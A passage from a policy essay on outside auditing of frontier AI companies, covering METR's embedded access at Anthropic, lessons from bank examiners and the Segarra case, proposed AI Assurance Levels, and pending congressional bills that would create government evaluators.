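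The limits on METR's access at Anthropic hinder scrutiny of security units more than scrutiny of models. METR can't see customer data, so it couldn't check whether an executive had asked the threat-intelligence team to look up a critic's account. It also can't see legally privileged information. If a developer's lawyers run a leak inquiry, as a lawyer did at HP, they may be able to claim privilege over many of its records. METR might then learn that an inquiry took place but be unable to judge whether it was proper.

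All four of OpenAI's outside assessors study models, training or tests, and thezvi points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

An internal auditor bound by the company's privacy rules is better placed than an outsider to read insider-risk files. But an embedded evaluator could receive a log with names removed, showing how many searches the unit ran, who approved each one and how many involved directors or people who had talked to evaluators. The evaluator could report anything odd to the independent directors. Executives might prefer that nobody look, so the right to see this log would need to be in the contract from the start.

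### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently inside the largest banks. Both work on site and see records that outsiders can't. But Anthropic invited METR, and no federal law requires it to do so again. A bank can't choose its examiners or set their terms, and a regulator can punish it for refusing them information.

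Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with the reading. Krell noted that banks, by contrast, get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

If managers softened one in 50 of a red team's reports, evaluators with time to compare 30 reports with their first drafts would have a 45% chance of finding at least one softened report (1 − 0.98³⁰). With time to compare 100, they would have an 87% chance. Six people may be enough to investigate a question they already have, as METR did with acceleration, but too few to notice a problem that nobody has pointed out to them.

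Even legal powers and a permanent office inside the company don't guarantee that outside examiners will report frankly. In 2011 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, as one of its examiners at Goldman Sachs. Segarra concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change this finding and she refused. The Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after about seven months.

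Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published extracts in 2014. The extracts included discussions of a Goldman deal that the leader of the Fed's team considered legal but shady. Critics were struck by how gently the team raised the deal with the bank.

The New York Fed rejected the allegations about its supervision and said it had dismissed Segarra entirely because of her performance, not for raising concerns about any bank. A judge threw out her lawsuit in 2014 on legal grounds, without a trial to establish whose account was right. An examiner can also be wrong, and a regulator has to be able to correct a weak finding before it reaches a bank. The recordings are better evidence that the team was deferential, as Segarra claimed, than of why she lost her job.

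If Segarra was right, her own employer silenced her, so Goldman didn't need to. METR's managers could face the same temptation, because they know that a harsh report might cost them the best access any outside group has. A colleague who wants to keep the relationship going might soften a conclusion reached by one of the six. Even if a company protects its red team from its own executives, it can still receive timid reports from the outsiders who check it.

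Unlike bank examiners, whose findings are normally confidential, METR can publish its findings, and other experts can criticise them. It could strengthen this advantage by rotating people out of Anthropic before they become too attached to the company, and by publishing any disagreement among its staff, as it did to some extent in November.

### Four levels of assurance

One proposal defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditors would also compare the developer's practices with relevant standards. Because readers can't judge how much to trust an assessment from terms such as "embedded" and "deep access", the proposal would grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4.

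AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems. AAL-4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. AAL-2 and AAL-3 fall between them, with progressively deeper checking and less reliance on the company's word.

Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI look closest to AAL-1. METR's work on acceleration went deeper because it covered a company's research as a whole, but it relied largely on data that Anthropic supplied. To approach AAL-4, evaluators would need to collect evidence themselves. For example, an evaluator who asks for all red-team reports and receives 40 can't tell whether any are missing, but would have a much better chance of finding out if they could search the company's document system and compare it with records of which tests used computing power.

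The highest level would be expensive and intrusive. A company might sensibly accept AAL-1 for a minor model and a much higher level for a system that does most of the company's research. Because the proposal covers security as well as safety, an audit could include how the insider-risk team protects model weights. It would examine misuse of that team against employees only if the audit standards also covered employees' rights.

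### Bills in Congress

Congress could give outside evaluators a legal right to enter the companies, so that they would not need an invitation. By early December 2026 its members had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. None has become law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

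Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would do this without binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which would give the regulator strong leverage when it asks for test results. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on access, because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It is still a discussion draft, with one Republican supporter.

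Anthropic has also shared its own draft with Congress, a variation on the FRONTIER Act, and the draft leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi judged it stronger than Trahan's bill in some ways and weaker in others, and objected that it would override much state law. Nathan Calvin, another critic, thought it would make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous system. By contrast, none of the three bills in Transformer's survey would override stronger state laws.

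Government evaluators would solve some of the problems with the current agreements, because a developer couldn't choose them, pay them or remove them after a harsh report. But they would have superiors in the executive branch, and a president might be able to dismiss them as Trump dismissed the inspectors general. A president who favoured rapid AI development might also appoint evaluators who would do little to scrutinise developers.

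Congress would have to be especially careful about giving government evaluators access to security units. Evaluators who could read a developer's insider-risk files could learn which employees had talked to journalists or members of Congress. A law could instead let evaluators check who approved each search, and require a judge's permission before they read anyone's messages. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they wouldn't apply until the middle of 2028.
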